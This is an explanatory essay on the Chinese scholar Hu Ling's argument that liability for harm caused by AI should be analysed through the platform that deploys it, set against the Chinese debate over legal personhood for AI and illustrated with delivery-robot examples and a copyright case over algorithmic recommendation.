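# Hu Ling on platforms and legal liability for artificial intelligence

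## What was the Chinese debate about making AI a legal person?

Around 2019 the Chinese legal scholar Hu Ling (胡凌), who specialises in internet law and especially the regulation of the digital economy, argued that when an artificial intelligence (AI) system harms someone, lawyers should analyse liability through the platform that deploys it. A platform here is a business that combines outside resources, data, algorithms and supporting services to organise production and exchange. Hu contrasted this with an approach then common in Chinese law journals, which began by asking whether an AI can be a legal person. *从开放资源到基础服务* (2019) ("From open resources to basic services"), Hu's article on platform regulation, lists Hu as an associate professor at the law school of Shanghai University of Finance and Economics; Hu is now at Peking University.

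### Legal subjects and the rules of liability

A legal subject, or legal person, is an entity that the law treats as able to hold rights, owe duties and answer for harm in its own name. In *人工智能体法律主体地位的法理反思* ("Jurisprudential reflections on the status of AI as a legal subject"), the legal theorist Feng Jie (冯洁, 2019) set out two conditions for being one. The factual condition is that the entity must have a capacity of will, so that it can understand that a rule exists and choose or correct its conduct accordingly. The normative condition is that the legal order must have reason to grant the status. Slaves met the factual condition but were not legal subjects, because lawmakers did not grant them that status.

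A company has no mind of its own, so it qualifies as a legal person through attribution. Its charter names people to act for it, and the law treats what they do in that role as the company's act. The reasons for this arrangement are mostly financial. Separate personality protects the company's assets from its investors' private creditors, stops investors from withdrawing their money when the business is in difficulty, and normally limits their losses to what they put in. Shi Jichun and Hu Liwen (2018), in *论法人* ("On juristic persons"), also stress that the entity continues as people come and go.

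Suppose a delivery robot hits a pedestrian and breaks their leg. Under fault liability, the pedestrian must show that someone fell short of a duty of care, which is the level of precaution the law requires before and during an activity. For example, the operator may have sent the robot out with worn brakes. If the operator took every reasonable precaution, the pedestrian gets nothing. Under strict liability, the operator pays even then, and the pedestrian only has to prove that the robot caused the injury.

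Product liability falls on producers and sellers and requires a defect. The American lawyer John Frank Weaver (韦弗, 2019), in *人工智能机器人的法律责任* ("The legal liability of AI robots"), a book extract in Chinese translation, lists the three kinds of defect in American law. This robot may have left the factory with a broken sensor (a manufacturing defect), the whole model may fail to detect people in dark clothing (a design defect), or the manual may not warn that the robot skids on wet stone (a warning defect).

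The safe harbour, by contrast, frees an online intermediary from liability for its users' wrongs if it acts properly once notified. Suppose the robot belonged to a trader who found customers through an online marketplace. If the marketplace received a complaint that the trader's robots were dangerous, it could invoke the rule only if it promptly took the listing down. The rule developed around online content, so it is an awkward fit for a physical injury like a broken leg. Even for online content, its protection has become less secure. *网络平台责任的理论与实践* ("Theory and practice of internet platform liability") describes recent efforts, in China and abroad, to make platforms police content beyond what the safe harbour requires.

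### The electronic person

The personhood debate grew quickly in 2017. In July the State Council, China's cabinet, published an AI development plan that called for clarifying AI's status as a legal subject, along with the related rights, duties and responsibilities. In October Saudi Arabia announced it was giving citizenship to Sophia, a talking humanoid robot. Yuan Zeng proposed a "limited" legal personality for AI in the journal *Oriental Law* (东方法学) the same year.

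At a technology fair in Shenzhen in November 2016, a robot called Xiaopang malfunctioned and smashed part of a glass stand, and one person was hurt. Wang Liming (王利明, 2018) cited the case in *人工智能时代对民法学的新挑战* ("New challenges to civil law in the age of AI") as one of the new difficulties for tort law. Because a robot runs on its own algorithms, Wang thought that responsibility should fall on whoever devised the program and not simply on the manufacturer. But several parties may have written the program together, and a victim may struggle to find the right one. Wang still saw no need to make robots legal persons. For now, Wang argued, robots are objects, and the Product Quality Law and the Tort Liability Law place responsibility on whoever made or managed them. Wang did not rule out personhood for more advanced machines.

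Guo Shaofei (郭少飞, 2018), in *“电子人”法律主体论* ("On the 'electronic person' as a legal subject"), argued for making AI a legal subject without waiting. Guo defined an electronic person as a device or system built with electronic technology that has features of human intelligence and acts autonomously. This excludes cash machines and automatic share-trading systems, which only follow steps people have fixed in advance. Guo argued that the law had at times counted animals and lifeless things as subjects, and that AI has the being, capacities and moral qualities on which legal status rests in theory.

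Guo also argued that there were precedents. Japan entered Paro, a robot seal used in caring for the elderly, in a family register in 2010, with its inventor listed as its father. In February 2016 the American road-safety regulator told Google that it could regard the company's self-driving system as a "driver". The European Parliament mentioned electronic personality in a resolution of February 2017. Guo also cited the robot Sophia. These examples are weak support, because the American regulator was answering a question about how vehicle safety standards apply to driverless cars, and the European Parliament asked only that officials consider the status among other options. Guo conceded that such cases were few and that some were only suggestions.

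Guo proposed two layers of liable parties. The electronic person would be liable first, and a responsible party behind it would pay for its harms indirectly and within narrower limits than an ordinary defendant. In the case of the delivery robot, the pedestrian would claim first against the robot, and the business behind it would face less liability. Guo presented this as an incentive to develop AI.

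A second argument concerned transaction costs, the costs of finding, judging, agreeing and enforcing a deal. Guo imagined a care robot that notices the household is short of supplies and orders good but expensive ones, which the patient thinks a waste of money. If the robot is an object, the patient must pay the whole bill, trusts the machine less and puts more effort into watching it. If the robot is an electronic person, it can act as the patient's agent, and the rules of agency can determine who is bound. Guo accepted that some purchases would be so far from the patient's wishes that they would have to be undone, but thought the savings would be much larger. Guo gave no figures to support this. When agency law releases the patient, the shop bears the loss unless the robot has money.

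### Where the robot's money would come from

Shi Guanbin (石冠彬, 2019) took up that problem in *人工智能民事主体资格论* ("On civil subject status for AI"). Shi first answered the doctrinal objections. Some opponents held that a legal subject needs reason, feeling and spirit. Shi replied that people with no legal capacity to act are civil subjects everywhere, though it is hard to say they have all of those qualities. Another objection was that personhood for machines would degrade human beings. Shi answered that companies have long been separate legal persons and have remained tools for making money.

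The assets would come from compulsory insurance, which Shi compared to a company's registered capital. Each robot would leave the factory with a set amount of liability cover. The owner could still own and sell the robot and keep its earnings. If the robot did harm, the insurance would pay first, but those earnings would also be available to victims. The owner could then insure the robot again, but if insurers refused, it would have to withdraw from civil life. An owner who sent out an uninsured robot would be jointly liable for all the consequences. Shi had outlined the core of this scheme a year earlier, in *论智能机器人创作物的著作权保护* (2018) ("On copyright protection for works created by intelligent robots"), as an addition to product liability.

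Shi Guanbin built the scheme but did not recommend it yet. Personhood could settle who owns what a machine writes and who pays when a driverless car crashes, but existing law could handle both. Shi apparently found no scholar who proposed personhood as the answer for driverless cars; the arguments there were about product liability, insurance and the duties of drivers. This weakens the case for personhood, since accidents were supposed to be its best example.

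Weaver had a narrower use for the idea, reserving personhood for harms that involved neither carelessness nor a defect. If a surgeon supervised an operating robot carelessly, the surgeon should pay, and if the robot was defective, the maker should. In one of Weaver's examples, a deer runs in front of a self-driving car, which swerves right. A second car swerves to avoid the first and hits a tree, and a passenger's arm is broken. Both cars took the safest course available, nobody was careless and nothing was defective, so the passenger can't get compensation under either fault liability or product liability.

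Weaver would hold the AI liable here and compensate the passenger from one of two sources. Each machine could carry its own insurance, with claims capped at the policy limit, or a surcharge on every AI product could finance a reserve fund for the whole industry. The passenger would have to prove only the injury and that the AI caused it, and would accept a smaller sum in return, much as injured workers do under workers' compensation. Weaver rejected making owners or manufacturers pay, arguing that people would stop buying or building the machines.

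The passenger with the broken arm is better off under this plan than under fault liability. But workers' compensation achieves the same result without making anything a legal person, and people pay the premiums under both systems.

### Closer to a chimpanzee than to a company

Feng pressed this point hardest. There are three ways to pay for harm that a robot causes. Its owner, maker or user can pay directly, in which case the robot is a tool. They can set up a compensation fund, in which case the fund is the legal person. Or they can buy compulsory insurance, as they do for cars, and spread the cost across society. None of the three requires the robot to be a legal person. A legislature could also cap what the people behind the machine must pay by writing the cap into a fund's rules, so personhood isn't needed for that either. Feng also saw that owners might abuse the status. If a dog had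 it and bit a passer-by, the owner could set aside a small sum as the dog's "own" property and tell the victim to claim only from that. A delivery company could do the same with its robots.

Feng also rejected the supporters' favourite comparison, between robots and companies. Supporters argued that if the law can make a person of a company, which has no body or mind, it can do the same for a robot. Feng replied that a company is a group of people, its rights and duties reduce to theirs, and it acts only because the law attributes human acts to it. In his view, nobody acts on a robot's behalf; the robot itself acts, and the law attributes the consequences to people.

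AI is therefore more like an animal, in Feng's account. A chimpanzee that is beaten for snatching another's banana learns to stop, but it learns only what happens when it snatches, never that it *ought* not to. Feng thought even advanced learning machines adjust to reward and penalty in the same way, without grasping a norm. Feng also rejected any halfway status, although *论机器人的法律人格* (2018) ("On the legal personality of robots") had proposed something close to one, in which AI would remain an object in principle and become a subject by legal fiction in particular situations. The claim about norms is the weaker part of Feng's case. Unlike the argument about who pays, it depends on a view of what machines can understand, which better machines could call into question, and it requires Feng to explain why an infant is a legal person.

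In a separate debate among criminal lawyers, Liu Xianquan and others argued that a robot that formed its own will and acted outside its programming could be guilty of a crime. Many of their critics replied only that existing machines were too primitive. Ye Liangfang (叶良芳, 2019), in *人工智能是适格的刑事责任主体吗？* ("Is AI a fit subject of criminal responsibility?"), thought this reply conceded too much, and argued that no AI could ever be guilty because it would lack general cognition, consciousness and emotion. The claim about cognition relied on the game-playing programs of the time and is less convincing now.

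The claim about emotion has held up better because it concerns the purpose of punishment. Punishment deters people by setting pain against the pleasure they expect from a crime, but a program does not fear having its data deleted. Ye noted that Western European courts tried animals in more than two hundred recorded cases between the ninth and nineteenth centuries, including the rats of Autun in 1522, and considered a return to the practice a step backwards. Ye did not see companies as a counterexample, because a fine on a company hurts its shareholders, who can respond by improving how it is run. Ye wanted research on how to divide duties of care for driverless cars among designers, makers, sellers, buyers and users, rather than on robot guilt.

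Liu Yanhong (刘艳红, 2019), in *人工智能法学研究的反智化批判* ("A critique of the anti-intellectual turn in AI law scholarship"), criticised the whole literature and argued that much of it studied false problems. Scholars wrote about thefts from cash machines as crimes of the AI age, though China had had cash machines since 1987. They built theories of robot guilt on the death of a worker at a Volkswagen plant in Germany in 2015, which Liu attributed to an ordinary automated machine. Liu also dismissed the robot Sophia as a publicity stunt. If an AI were a legal person, Liu asked, would engineers need its consent to edit its code, and could anyone still own it? Liu said the proposed "punishments", such as deleting data or altering programs, were what repair shops did every day, and that insurance for AI would still use human property to cover a human liability.

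Shi Guanbin answered that copyright in machine-made works and liability for driverless cars were real problems whatever one thought of Sophia, but agreed that drafting laws for a superintelligence would be foolish. Shi and Liu disagreed less than Liu's tone suggests, since Liu also accepted that technology changes what care the law should expect of people.

### A common starting point

In *智能机器人法律人格问题论析* ("An analysis of the legal personality of intelligent robots"), Sun Zhanli (孙占利, 2018) stated that lawyers cannot settle liability until they settle whether a robot can be a legal subject. Most of these writers assumed the same, so supporters and opponents alike argued from the nature of the machine. Guo found that it had autonomy, Feng that it lacked a sense of obligation, and Ye that it lacked consciousness. Shi Guanbin based the case for legal personality on human benefit, but would still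 need a standard of intelligence to decide which robots qualified. Even Liu, in exposing false problems, measured cash machines and factory robots against a definition of true autonomy.

Yu Chong (于冲), in *刑事合规视野下人工智能的刑法评价进路* ("Criminal law's approach to AI from the standpoint of compliance"), complained that criminal lawyers had become stuck on whether AI is a legal subject and had neglected data security and the control of algorithms. Yu argued that the law should judge the developer's conduct, which, like Wang's and Ye's arguments, returns the question to people and firms. But an accident in which a delivery robot hits a pedestrian may involve the robot's maker, a trader who owns it and a company whose app took the order and chose the route. Ye's list of designers, makers, sellers, buyers and users has no separate entry for the app company, the party Hu put first.

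## Why does Hu Ling start from the platform and not the machine?

Hu starts from the platform company because of a theory about how the digital economy produces things, which doesn't depend on a theory of what machines are. Hu's article on AI liability is apparently *平台视角中的人工智能法律责任* ("Legal liability for AI from the platform's perspective"), published in the *SJTU Law Review* (交大法学) in 2019. Neither its text nor an abstract seems to be available online, so exactly how it dealt with personhood is uncertain. But two of Hu's other articles, from 2018 and 2019, explain how platforms work and why lawyers should study them, and they lead to the same starting point.

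Both articles show that Hu distrusted the vocabulary of the AI debate. In *论赛博空间的架构及其法律意蕴* (2018) ("On the architecture of cyberspace and its legal implications"), Hu complained that a constant supply of new concepts, such as "sharing", "connecting everything" and "intelligence", makes scholars forget the original questions about the internet and follow fashionable ideology. Hu's article on platform regulation opens with a similar complaint. Hu wrote that slogans like "the age of big data" and "the age of artificial intelligence" each describe some feature of the digital economy but leave out the platform, which is the force behind it.

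### How a platform works

Hu thought people used the word "platform" too loosely, sometimes only for giants like Baidu, Alibaba and Tencent. In Hu's account, a platform can take any form, such as a phone, an operating system, a browser, an app or a website, as long as the business behind it combines four elements: resources, data, algorithms and basic services. Size and market share are not the main test.

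The process begins with resources that are scattered or idle, such as a private car that sits unused most of the day. Information technology makes it easy for strangers to find each other and make a deal, so a platform can draw in cars, labour and goods that it doesn't own. It often attracts one side of the market by subsidising it at the expense of the other. For example, passengers might get cheap rides while drivers pay a commission.

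Every exchange also produces data. Hu described this data as a by-product of people's activity, which the platform collects into a pool more useful than any one person's data. Algorithms analyse the pool, predict what people will want and match them with someone who can supply it. Better matches lead to more trades, which produce more data.

Basic services are what hold this together, and Hu thought earlier writers had neglected them. Lower information costs alone would have left internet companies as media businesses living off advertising, because somebody still has to move the money and deliver the goods. Hu listed nine core services:

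- technical services
- data storage and analysis
- payment and settlement
- logistics
- authentication, such as identity checks
- credit ratings
- financial services
- dispute resolution
- managing and steering users' behaviour

The mix of these services varies by platform, with location and navigation mattering more to a ride-hailing company, for instance. Hu thought they had unusual room to grow in China because its offline infrastructure for large-scale trade was underdeveloped, particularly for small groups and individuals. State-owned companies ran much of that infrastructure and were slow to respond to new technology, so private platforms built their own.

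In Hu's scheme, AI belongs among a platform's algorithms. As trades and data multiply, a platform needs automated systems to manage transactions, choose which content and advertisements to show, and search the data for new ways to make money. Hu called AI "productive", meaning that it is deeply embedded in the production process and serves the platform economy. Hu's footnote here refers to an earlier essay, *人工智能的法律想象* ("The legal imagination of artificial intelligence"), published in *Beijing Cultural Review* (文化纵横) in 2017. The software that picks a delivery robot's route would be one of the platform's algorithms, and the robot itself would be part of logistics.

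Hu thought platforms competed mainly over resources, data and basic services, and did not consider algorithms the most important element. Better algorithms at most cut running costs and improved matching. Hu's clearest example was the case of Wei Zexi, a student who died in 2016 after an ineffective cancer treatment he had found through Baidu's search engine. Hu pointed out that the changes required of Baidu afterwards, and its own efforts to become more competitive, had nothing to do with optimising its algorithm. The scandal was largely about hospitals paying for prominent places in the results, and a lawyer who asked only how intelligent the search engine was could miss that.

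Hu later revised the list of elements. According to Nishant Dilip Sharma's review of Hu's 2024 book *数字架构与法律* ("Digital Architecture and Law"), the four are now accounts, data pools, algorithms and scoring systems. Algorithms are still one part of a system of production that a company owns. Hu may have given AI a larger role since then. RegHorizon's short profile, *Hu Ling*, lists a current interest in how AI "as productive organization" affects the legal system. If AI did the organising itself, it would be harder to separate the machine from the platform.

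### Control through design

The 2018 article also explains how these companies control what happens on their platforms. The American legal scholar Lawrence Lessig had argued that the technical design, or "architecture", of the internet regulates people's behaviour alongside law, markets and social norms. Hu added that architecture is also a way of producing value. Hu called the companies that build it "architecture enterprises", because economists' theories of platforms explained how trades create value but not how much the companies shape those trades.

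Hu gives the example of Didi, the Chinese ride-hailing company, whose app hides passengers' trip details from drivers so that they can't turn down trips they dislike. Drivers and passengers speak through virtual phone numbers, which makes harassment harder. Hu noted that ride-hailing drivers and livestreamers are not the platforms' employees, yet platforms manage and monitor them far more closely than a traditional company would. Meanwhile, platforms have pressed for fewer administrative duties and more autonomy since the early days of the safe harbour.

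Hu also thought that existing legal ideas could cover much of what seemed new about AI. He saw the common worry that AI systems were "black boxes", whose workings outsiders could not inspect, as partly a question about where an architecture's boundaries lie and what its owner must disclose. Lawyers already had to ask that question about cookies, cameras and phone software.

### From production to liability

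Together, the two articles support an argument along these lines:

1. AI that harms someone is normally working inside an organised business.
2. That business controls how the AI is used and profits from it.
3. Whoever controls an activity and profits from it should answer for the harm it does.
4. The law should therefore look first to that business, without waiting to settle what kind of thing the AI is.

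This is a reconstruction, and Hu may have put it differently in the liability article. Each step is open to challenge.

Many AI systems work inside an organised business, but often that business isn't a platform. By Hu's definition, a company that specialises in one service, such as a courier firm, hardly counts as one. If a courier firm owned the delivery robot and took orders directly, there would be no platform to sue. The same is true of a hospital that buys a surgical robot. But the courier firm and the hospital also control and profit from their machines, so Hu's argument can still apply to them. The argument needs a business that deploys the AI, and platforms are the cases where lawyers are most likely to overlook that business. It fails for a hobbyist who builds a robot at home, because no business is involved.

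Control is harder to establish. Hu grouped food-delivery platforms with Android and peer-to-peer lending as businesses with weak control, because they outsource more of their basic services. Taobao, Apple's iOS and the ride-hailing companies provide more of these services themselves and have strong control. So if the robot was delivering food, the app company may be less clearly in control than it first appeared.

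However, Hu also observed that one reason to outsource a service is to avoid direct liability for harm. Even then, the platform must keep enough control, especially over data, to coordinate the work. If weak control were a complete excuse, platforms could escape liability by outsourcing the dangerous tasks. It makes more sense to ask what the platform was able to control, and Hu wrote that a platform's responsibility should match both how far it intervenes in a transaction and how far it is able to intervene.

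Users can have control too, and Hu's 2018 article placed architectures on a scale according to how much they have. The scale runs from architectures whose basic functions and default settings users must accept to ones where users can change them without the company's permission or even design their own. Hu thought the way responsibility is shared should depend on where an architecture falls on the scale. One of Hu's cases was a camera from the Chinese technology company 360 that shops used for livestreaming, which raised the question of whether shops had to tell customers that a broadcast had begun. 360 made the broadcast possible, but the shop installed the camera where customers would walk past it.

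The company that runs the service may not have built the AI either. *人工智能应用责任的主体识别与归责设计* ("Identifying the responsible parties and designing liability for AI applications"), a 2024 article on China's future AI law, separates developers, providers and users. It argues that the developer should not be the first party held liable, and it defines the provider's and user's positions differently for AI products and AI services. This fits Hu's emphasis on deployment, but control of the AI may still be split among two or three businesses.

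A company doesn't need to predict a robot's every movement to decide whether to send it out, on which streets and at what speed. This answers a defender of personhood who might object that nobody controls a system that learns for itself and produces results its developers can't foresee. Similarly, a zoo is legally responsible if its tiger gets out, even though it can't predict what the tiger will do.

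Profit is a weaker reason to single out the platform. The robot's maker profits from selling it, the restaurant gains a customer, and a new delivery company may lose money on every order while it tries to attract users. According to Hu, the platform differs because it can gain from everyone's trades at once, since each trade adds to its data. This is a reason to include the platform among the liable parties, but not to excuse the others.

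The idea that whoever controls and profits from a service should be liable for its harms is a moral and legal principle, and no description of the digital economy can prove it. Its best support in Hu's work on regulation is the practical point that a platform can reduce risks in advance through its rules, identity checks and dispute procedures. An injured pedestrian can't do this, and a robot can't redesign the service it is part of. But the principle doesn't settle whether the victim must prove fault. Hong Wu, in *Fault-Based Liability for Artificial Intelligence Torts*, also rejects legal personality for AI but holds that liability should generally depend on fault, and that calling an activity "high-risk" cannot by itself justify strict liability.

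### Is personhood impossible or only unnecessary?

Hu's argument doesn't show that an AI cannot be a legal person. Li Ling, Bai Shuoyang and Xiong Siqi (2025) try to show this in *生成式人工智能主体资质的本体论辨析* ("An ontological analysis of generative AI's qualification as a subject"), drawing on the history of philosophy to ask what makes something a subject or a person. They conclude that generative AI can't be a subject, have personal dignity or bear responsibility. They also complain that most of the debate only weighs practical functions against technical reality. Hu's argument is closer to the kind they complain about, but it has the advantage of holding even if they are wrong about machines.

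Legal personhood for machines is compatible with platform liability. Human employees are legal persons with minds of their own, and their employers are still liable for harm they cause at work. A legislature could likewise make the delivery robot a legal person and still hold the app company liable. The argument therefore shows at most that victims don't need personhood for machines when there is a business they can sue.

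Starting from the platform also gives a reason to be wary of legal personhood for robots. Platforms already profit from drivers whom they control closely but don't employ. A robot with legal personality could become another such worker, but one that has no savings and doesn't bargain for better terms. The platform could then send victims to the robot for compensation, which is the abuse Feng warned about. Keeping the platform liable alongside the robot would prevent this, but it would also remove much of the platform's benefit from the robot's new status.

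Defenders of personhood can fairly reply that "unnecessary" is a weak objection. People could already trade through partnerships and contracts before the law gave companies separate personality, and the law did so because separate personality was useful. Shi Guanbin took this view of AI. Weaver's deer accident looks like a case where personhood might be useful, because identifying the company that ran the cars doesn't explain why it should pay when there was neither fault nor defect. Strict liability would also compensate the passenger, but it needs its own justification.

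Another reply is that lawyers still have to examine the machine after they have found the right business. Wu Yisen (吴贻森, 2025), in *人工智能犯罪归责的行为主体论路径* ("The acting-subject approach to attributing AI crime"), argues that treating AI purely as a tool cannot fully account for its autonomy. Wu Yisen would recognise some AI systems as able to act, but not as capable of criminal responsibility. Courts could then draw on existing rules about accomplices who go beyond the agreed plan and supervisors who fail to supervise. Suppose the robot leaves its approved route to save time and hits someone on a footpath. To decide whether the app company should have prevented this, a court has to know how independently the robot chose the detour and whether anyone could have expected it. This is a good reason to study what the machine did, but not to make the robot a legal person that can own money and be sued.

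The case for personhood is probably strongest when the business no longer exists. A company might release a fleet of robots and go bankrupt while they are still running. Shi's compulsory insurance would help, because the cover would outlast the company. But as Feng argued, insurance doesn't depend on personhood. The law could let victims claim directly from the insurer.

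## How would responsibility be divided under this view?

Under the matching principle in Hu's article on platform regulation, a platform's share of responsibility depends on both its intervention in a transaction and its ability to intervene. Hu conceded that the boundary is hard to draw in practice. That article is about platforms in general, and Hu may have refined the principle in the one on AI liability.

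Ability counts so that platforms can't escape liability by stepping back from dangerous tasks. But if only ability counted, the largest platforms would be liable for nearly everything, since a company with enough engineers and data could in theory monitor almost any activity. Hu did not say whether ability should prevail when a platform could have stepped in but didn't.

Hu accepted that platforms are not liable as employers for the people who work through them. But under the principle, platforms should owe a high duty of care for some kinds of wrong, and a lower duty, or only what the safe harbour requires, for others.

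### Neutral conduits and single enterprises

Platforms often argue that they deserve lighter liability because they are neutral. The idea comes from telecommunications, where a phone company carries calls without choosing them and nobody blames it for a fraud planned over the phone. Hu replied that many platforms gave up neutrality long ago. They organise other people's cars, goods and labour for profit, and sometimes shut out a competitor's services. The neutrality argument treats the platform as separate from the activity on it, and so leaves out where the platform's value comes from and how freely it chooses what to carry.

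Hu also rejected the opposite extreme, which treats a platform and everything on it as one enterprise and requires the platform to vet as much as possible. Hu objected that this raises management costs. Hu's account of production suggests a second objection, that platforms have only loose ties to the people and goods they bring together.

Hu thought almost every existing rule on platform liability fell between these extremes, sometimes at random, and partly blamed scholars. Some were still asking the questions raised by the American copyright cases over Sony's video recorders and Napster's file sharing, and had missed how much platforms had changed since. Others wanted to label platforms "quasi-public utilities" and write new laws for them.

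In the delivery robot case, an app that only lists traders' phone numbers is close to a conduit, but one that assigns the order, sets the deadline and picks the route has helped to create the danger, even if its operator has never owned a robot.

### Paying before the accident or after it

Hu described platform liability as essentially the cost of managing risks that the platform can't foresee. A platform can pay this cost in advance through its basic services, or afterwards, when victims, regulators and the press put pressure on it and it loses money and reputation.

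The delivery app, for example, could refuse robots with unserviced brakes, lower speeds near schools and suspend traders after repeated complaints. Hu wanted regulators to encourage this kind of investment, so that responsibility would move from outside the platform to inside it. Hu supported this with empirical research by Dai Xin and Shen Xinwang, which found that self-regulation is better suited to the huge volume of content and trade on platforms.

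A platform that writes the rules and judges the disputes may favour itself. Hu's partial answer was to have regulators examine whether platforms' rules and standard contracts are fair. That helps traders and customers, who have agreed to those contracts. The pedestrian has no account with the app and never agreed to its terms, so its ratings and dispute procedures may do nothing for them. Liability imposed from outside the platform therefore matters more for injuries to bystanders than for the disputes Hu mostly had in mind.

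### When a platform tolerates a risk

Outside liability works only if it costs enough. In a footnote, Hu gave a condition under which it fails, which amounts to this:

**A platform tolerates a risk when *p* × *L* is well below *G*.**

Here *p* is the probability that a regulator or victim holds the platform to account, *L* is the liability it then faces, and *G* is the money it gains by letting the risk continue.

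As an invented example, suppose the delivery app saves 10 million yuan by not inspecting traders' robots. It has a 10% chance of being held liable, in which case it would owe 40 million yuan. The expected cost is 4 million yuan, so skipping the inspections leaves the company 6 million yuan better off on average. At the same 10% chance, liability would have to exceed 100 million yuan to deter it. Alternatively, the law could leave liability at 40 million yuan and raise the chance of enforcement above 25%.

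Hu's evidence that Chinese liability was too low came from unfair-competition cases between internet companies. Around 2012, courts in most of these cases awarded 400,000 yuan, because later courts copied the early judgments. Hu thought this was wholly out of proportion to what the wrongdoers gained. Suing became largely a way to attract public condemnation, and companies protected themselves by making their data harder to reach and signing exclusive contracts, which made platforms more closed. But these disputes were over content and data, and awards for physical injury may follow a different pattern.

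Hu noted that tolerating a risk also damages a company's reputation and eventually its share price, and that this hurts large platforms far more than small ones. Suppose that being held to account would also cost the delivery company 70 million yuan in market value. Its expected cost would rise to 10% of 110 million yuan, or 11 million yuan, just enough to make inspections worthwhile. A start-up with no reputation to lose would still expect to pay only 4 million yuan.

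Hu inferred that it is efficient for regulators to "grasp the large and let go of the small" (抓大放小). The reasoning seems to be that each penalty deters a large platform more, because bad publicity adds to it. But if reputation already restrains large platforms, legal penalties matter most for small ones, which could support the opposite policy. Raising *L* may not work on small platforms, though, because a start-up with 5 million yuan in the bank can't pay 100 million. More frequent inspections or compulsory insurance would probably work better.

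### Liability and market structure

Hu had another reason to be lenient with small firms. Basic services are expensive to set up but cost almost nothing to extend to one more transaction. Suppose a new rule requires every delivery platform to run a safety team costing 5 million yuan a year (these numbers are invented too). A platform with 100 million orders a year pays 0.05 yuan per order, while a start-up with 100,000 orders pays 50 yuan.

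Hu expected that if lawmakers set duties at a level that large platforms can bear, many small firms would either join those platforms and use their free basic services or leave the market. Hu saw this as one reason some large platforms had opened to outside developers. A large platform may therefore benefit from heavier liability even if it campaigns against it, because the platform attracts businesses that would otherwise have set up on their own or joined a smaller competitor. Duties that start-ups can bear would bring in more competitors but give regulators more work.

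Hu supported this with reasoning about incentives, assuming other things stay equal, and gave no figures. The argument is stronger for screening, licensing and monitoring, which have large fixed costs that small firms struggle to cover, than for compensation. Compensation mostly rises with the number of accidents, so a firm with few orders should normally face few claims. One serious claim could still bankrupt it, but insurance can spread that cost.

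### Lighter duties in new markets

Hu saw two broad approaches to regulation. Regulators could raise liability, enforce it strictly and restrict licences, which would push new businesses onto a few large platforms. The platforms' better services would reduce the risk of harm, but the market would be less lively. Regulators could instead focus on the large firms and enforce the rules loosely against the rest, in effect setting different levels of liability. New businesses would have room to grow, but there would be more accidents and higher public costs.

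Hu looked for a path between the two but leaned towards the market. In new markets, Hu would lower mandatory liability so that platforms could experiment with regulating themselves. Hu would also have the government gradually issue more of the licences that China requires for payment, logistics and other services. Under Hu's proposal, users could take their data to another platform, and workers and developers could switch freely. Platforms would then have to compete by improving their basic services, and the level and quality of their responsibility would rise over time.

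So looking first to the platform does not always mean making it pay more. *网络平台责任的理论与实践* describes platform liability as a way for the law to use a platform's powers as a "gatekeeper", and it likewise calls for rules compatible with market incentives.

Delivery robots are themselves a new market, which creates a problem. If a start-up owes less than an established firm when its robot breaks a pedestrian's leg, the pedestrian is in effect subsidising competition, even though the injury is just as serious. Lawmakers could avoid this by easing new firms' screening and licensing duties while still requiring full compensation for physical injury. Hu's article doesn't distinguish between those duties and compensation, but its argument about fixed costs is compatible with doing so.

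### A recommendation algorithm in court

A Chinese copyright case shows how the matching principle might apply to an algorithm. The video company iQIYI held the exclusive online rights to *Story of Yanxi Palace*, a hit television series. Users of Toutiao, a news and video app run by ByteDance, uploaded clips from it, and the app's algorithm recommended them to other users. When iQIYI sued, ByteDance made a version of the neutrality argument, saying that users had cut and uploaded the clips and that it had only provided storage space.

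The Haidian District court in Beijing disagreed, according to a Chinese commentary translated by CSIS, an American think tank. It found that ByteDance owed a higher duty of care because it had recommended the clips as well as stored them. The court ordered the company to pay 1.5 million yuan in damages and 500,000 yuan in legal costs. This fits the first part of Hu's principle, since ByteDance's greater intervention increased its responsibility.

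iQIYI's warning letters had not included links to the clips, but the court found that ByteDance had good reason to know about them from the fame of the series, the way its algorithm worked, the number of views and users' feedback. In the court's view, ByteDance could have limited the range of material it recommended, adjusted how the algorithm recommended clips, and sent clips already in circulation for a second review, even if the algorithm could not recognise what was in them. ByteDance said it had taken measures, but infringing clips kept appearing afterwards.

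The court held ByteDance liable for assisting its users' infringement, not as the author of everything on Toutiao, because the company should have known about the clips and did too little. The commentary CSIS translated also warns of the danger of going further, since a platform that fears liability may stop recommending clips that are arguably lawful, such as those that used only a few images from the series.

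*网络服务平台算法推荐的著作权侵权认定规则* ("Rules for determining copyright infringement in algorithmic recommendation by online platforms") goes further than the court by calling such platforms "pseudo-neutral". It concludes that they can hardly escape liability by claiming technical neutrality, and that their duty to review and filter should depend on the type of service, conduct and material. But Li Hongjiang and Qiao Yuda write in a note for the law firm Guantao that the outcome of such cases is quite uncertain, partly because judges have discretion over the main factors. Hu likewise admits that the line is hard to draw.

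Hu's *作为规则的推荐算法* (2023) ("Recommendation algorithms as rules") divides algorithms into "productive" ones and "auxiliary" ones, which are closer to public infrastructure. Hu argued that the need to turn algorithms into rules grows as platforms take on more responsibility, and varies with the algorithm's function and field. Toutiao's recommendations would presumably count as productive, while a tool that checks users' identities looks more like an auxiliary one. A court applying the matching principle would therefore have to look at each algorithm separately, even within one app.

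### Fault, proof and shares

The matching principle doesn't settle whether the platform must be at fault to be liable. A court could make the delivery app pay only if it used its control carelessly, or simply because it had control. Hong Wu would generally require fault. *人工智能应用责任的主体识别与归责设计* proposes strict liability for high-risk AI, presumed fault for limited-risk AI and ordinary fault for low-risk AI. Presumed fault means the business pays unless it can show it took proper care. Under this scheme, the pedestrian's claim would depend heavily on the risk category of delivery robots, which Hu's principle can't determine.

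Hu's principle also doesn't specify who bears the burden of proof. The records of how the app chose a route are on the company's servers, so a pedestrian may be unable to show how far the company intervened, which is the fact the principle depends on. *人工智能致损对传统《侵权责任法》的挑战及立法回应* ("The challenge of AI damage to traditional tort law and the legislative response") proposes reversing the burden of proof for design defects in AI, because victims find them so hard to prove. That proposal is about product liability, but the same reasoning could apply to a platform's control.

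Several businesses may have contributed to one accident. In cases like iQIYI's, China's Civil Code makes a platform jointly and severally liable with a user if it knew or should have known of the user's wrongdoing and failed to act. The victim can claim the full amount from either, which makes it easier to collect, but the businesses must still divide the damages among themselves.

Suppose the app set a tight deadline, the trader neglected the brakes and the maker's sensor was slow to detect people. Hu's principle implies that the app should bear more responsibility than it would if it had only passed on the order, but doesn't determine whether its share is 20% or 60%. Hu's concern for small firms complicates the answer, because the trader had the most control over the brakes but is probably the business least able to pay.

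## How have other scholars and Chinese law answered the question?

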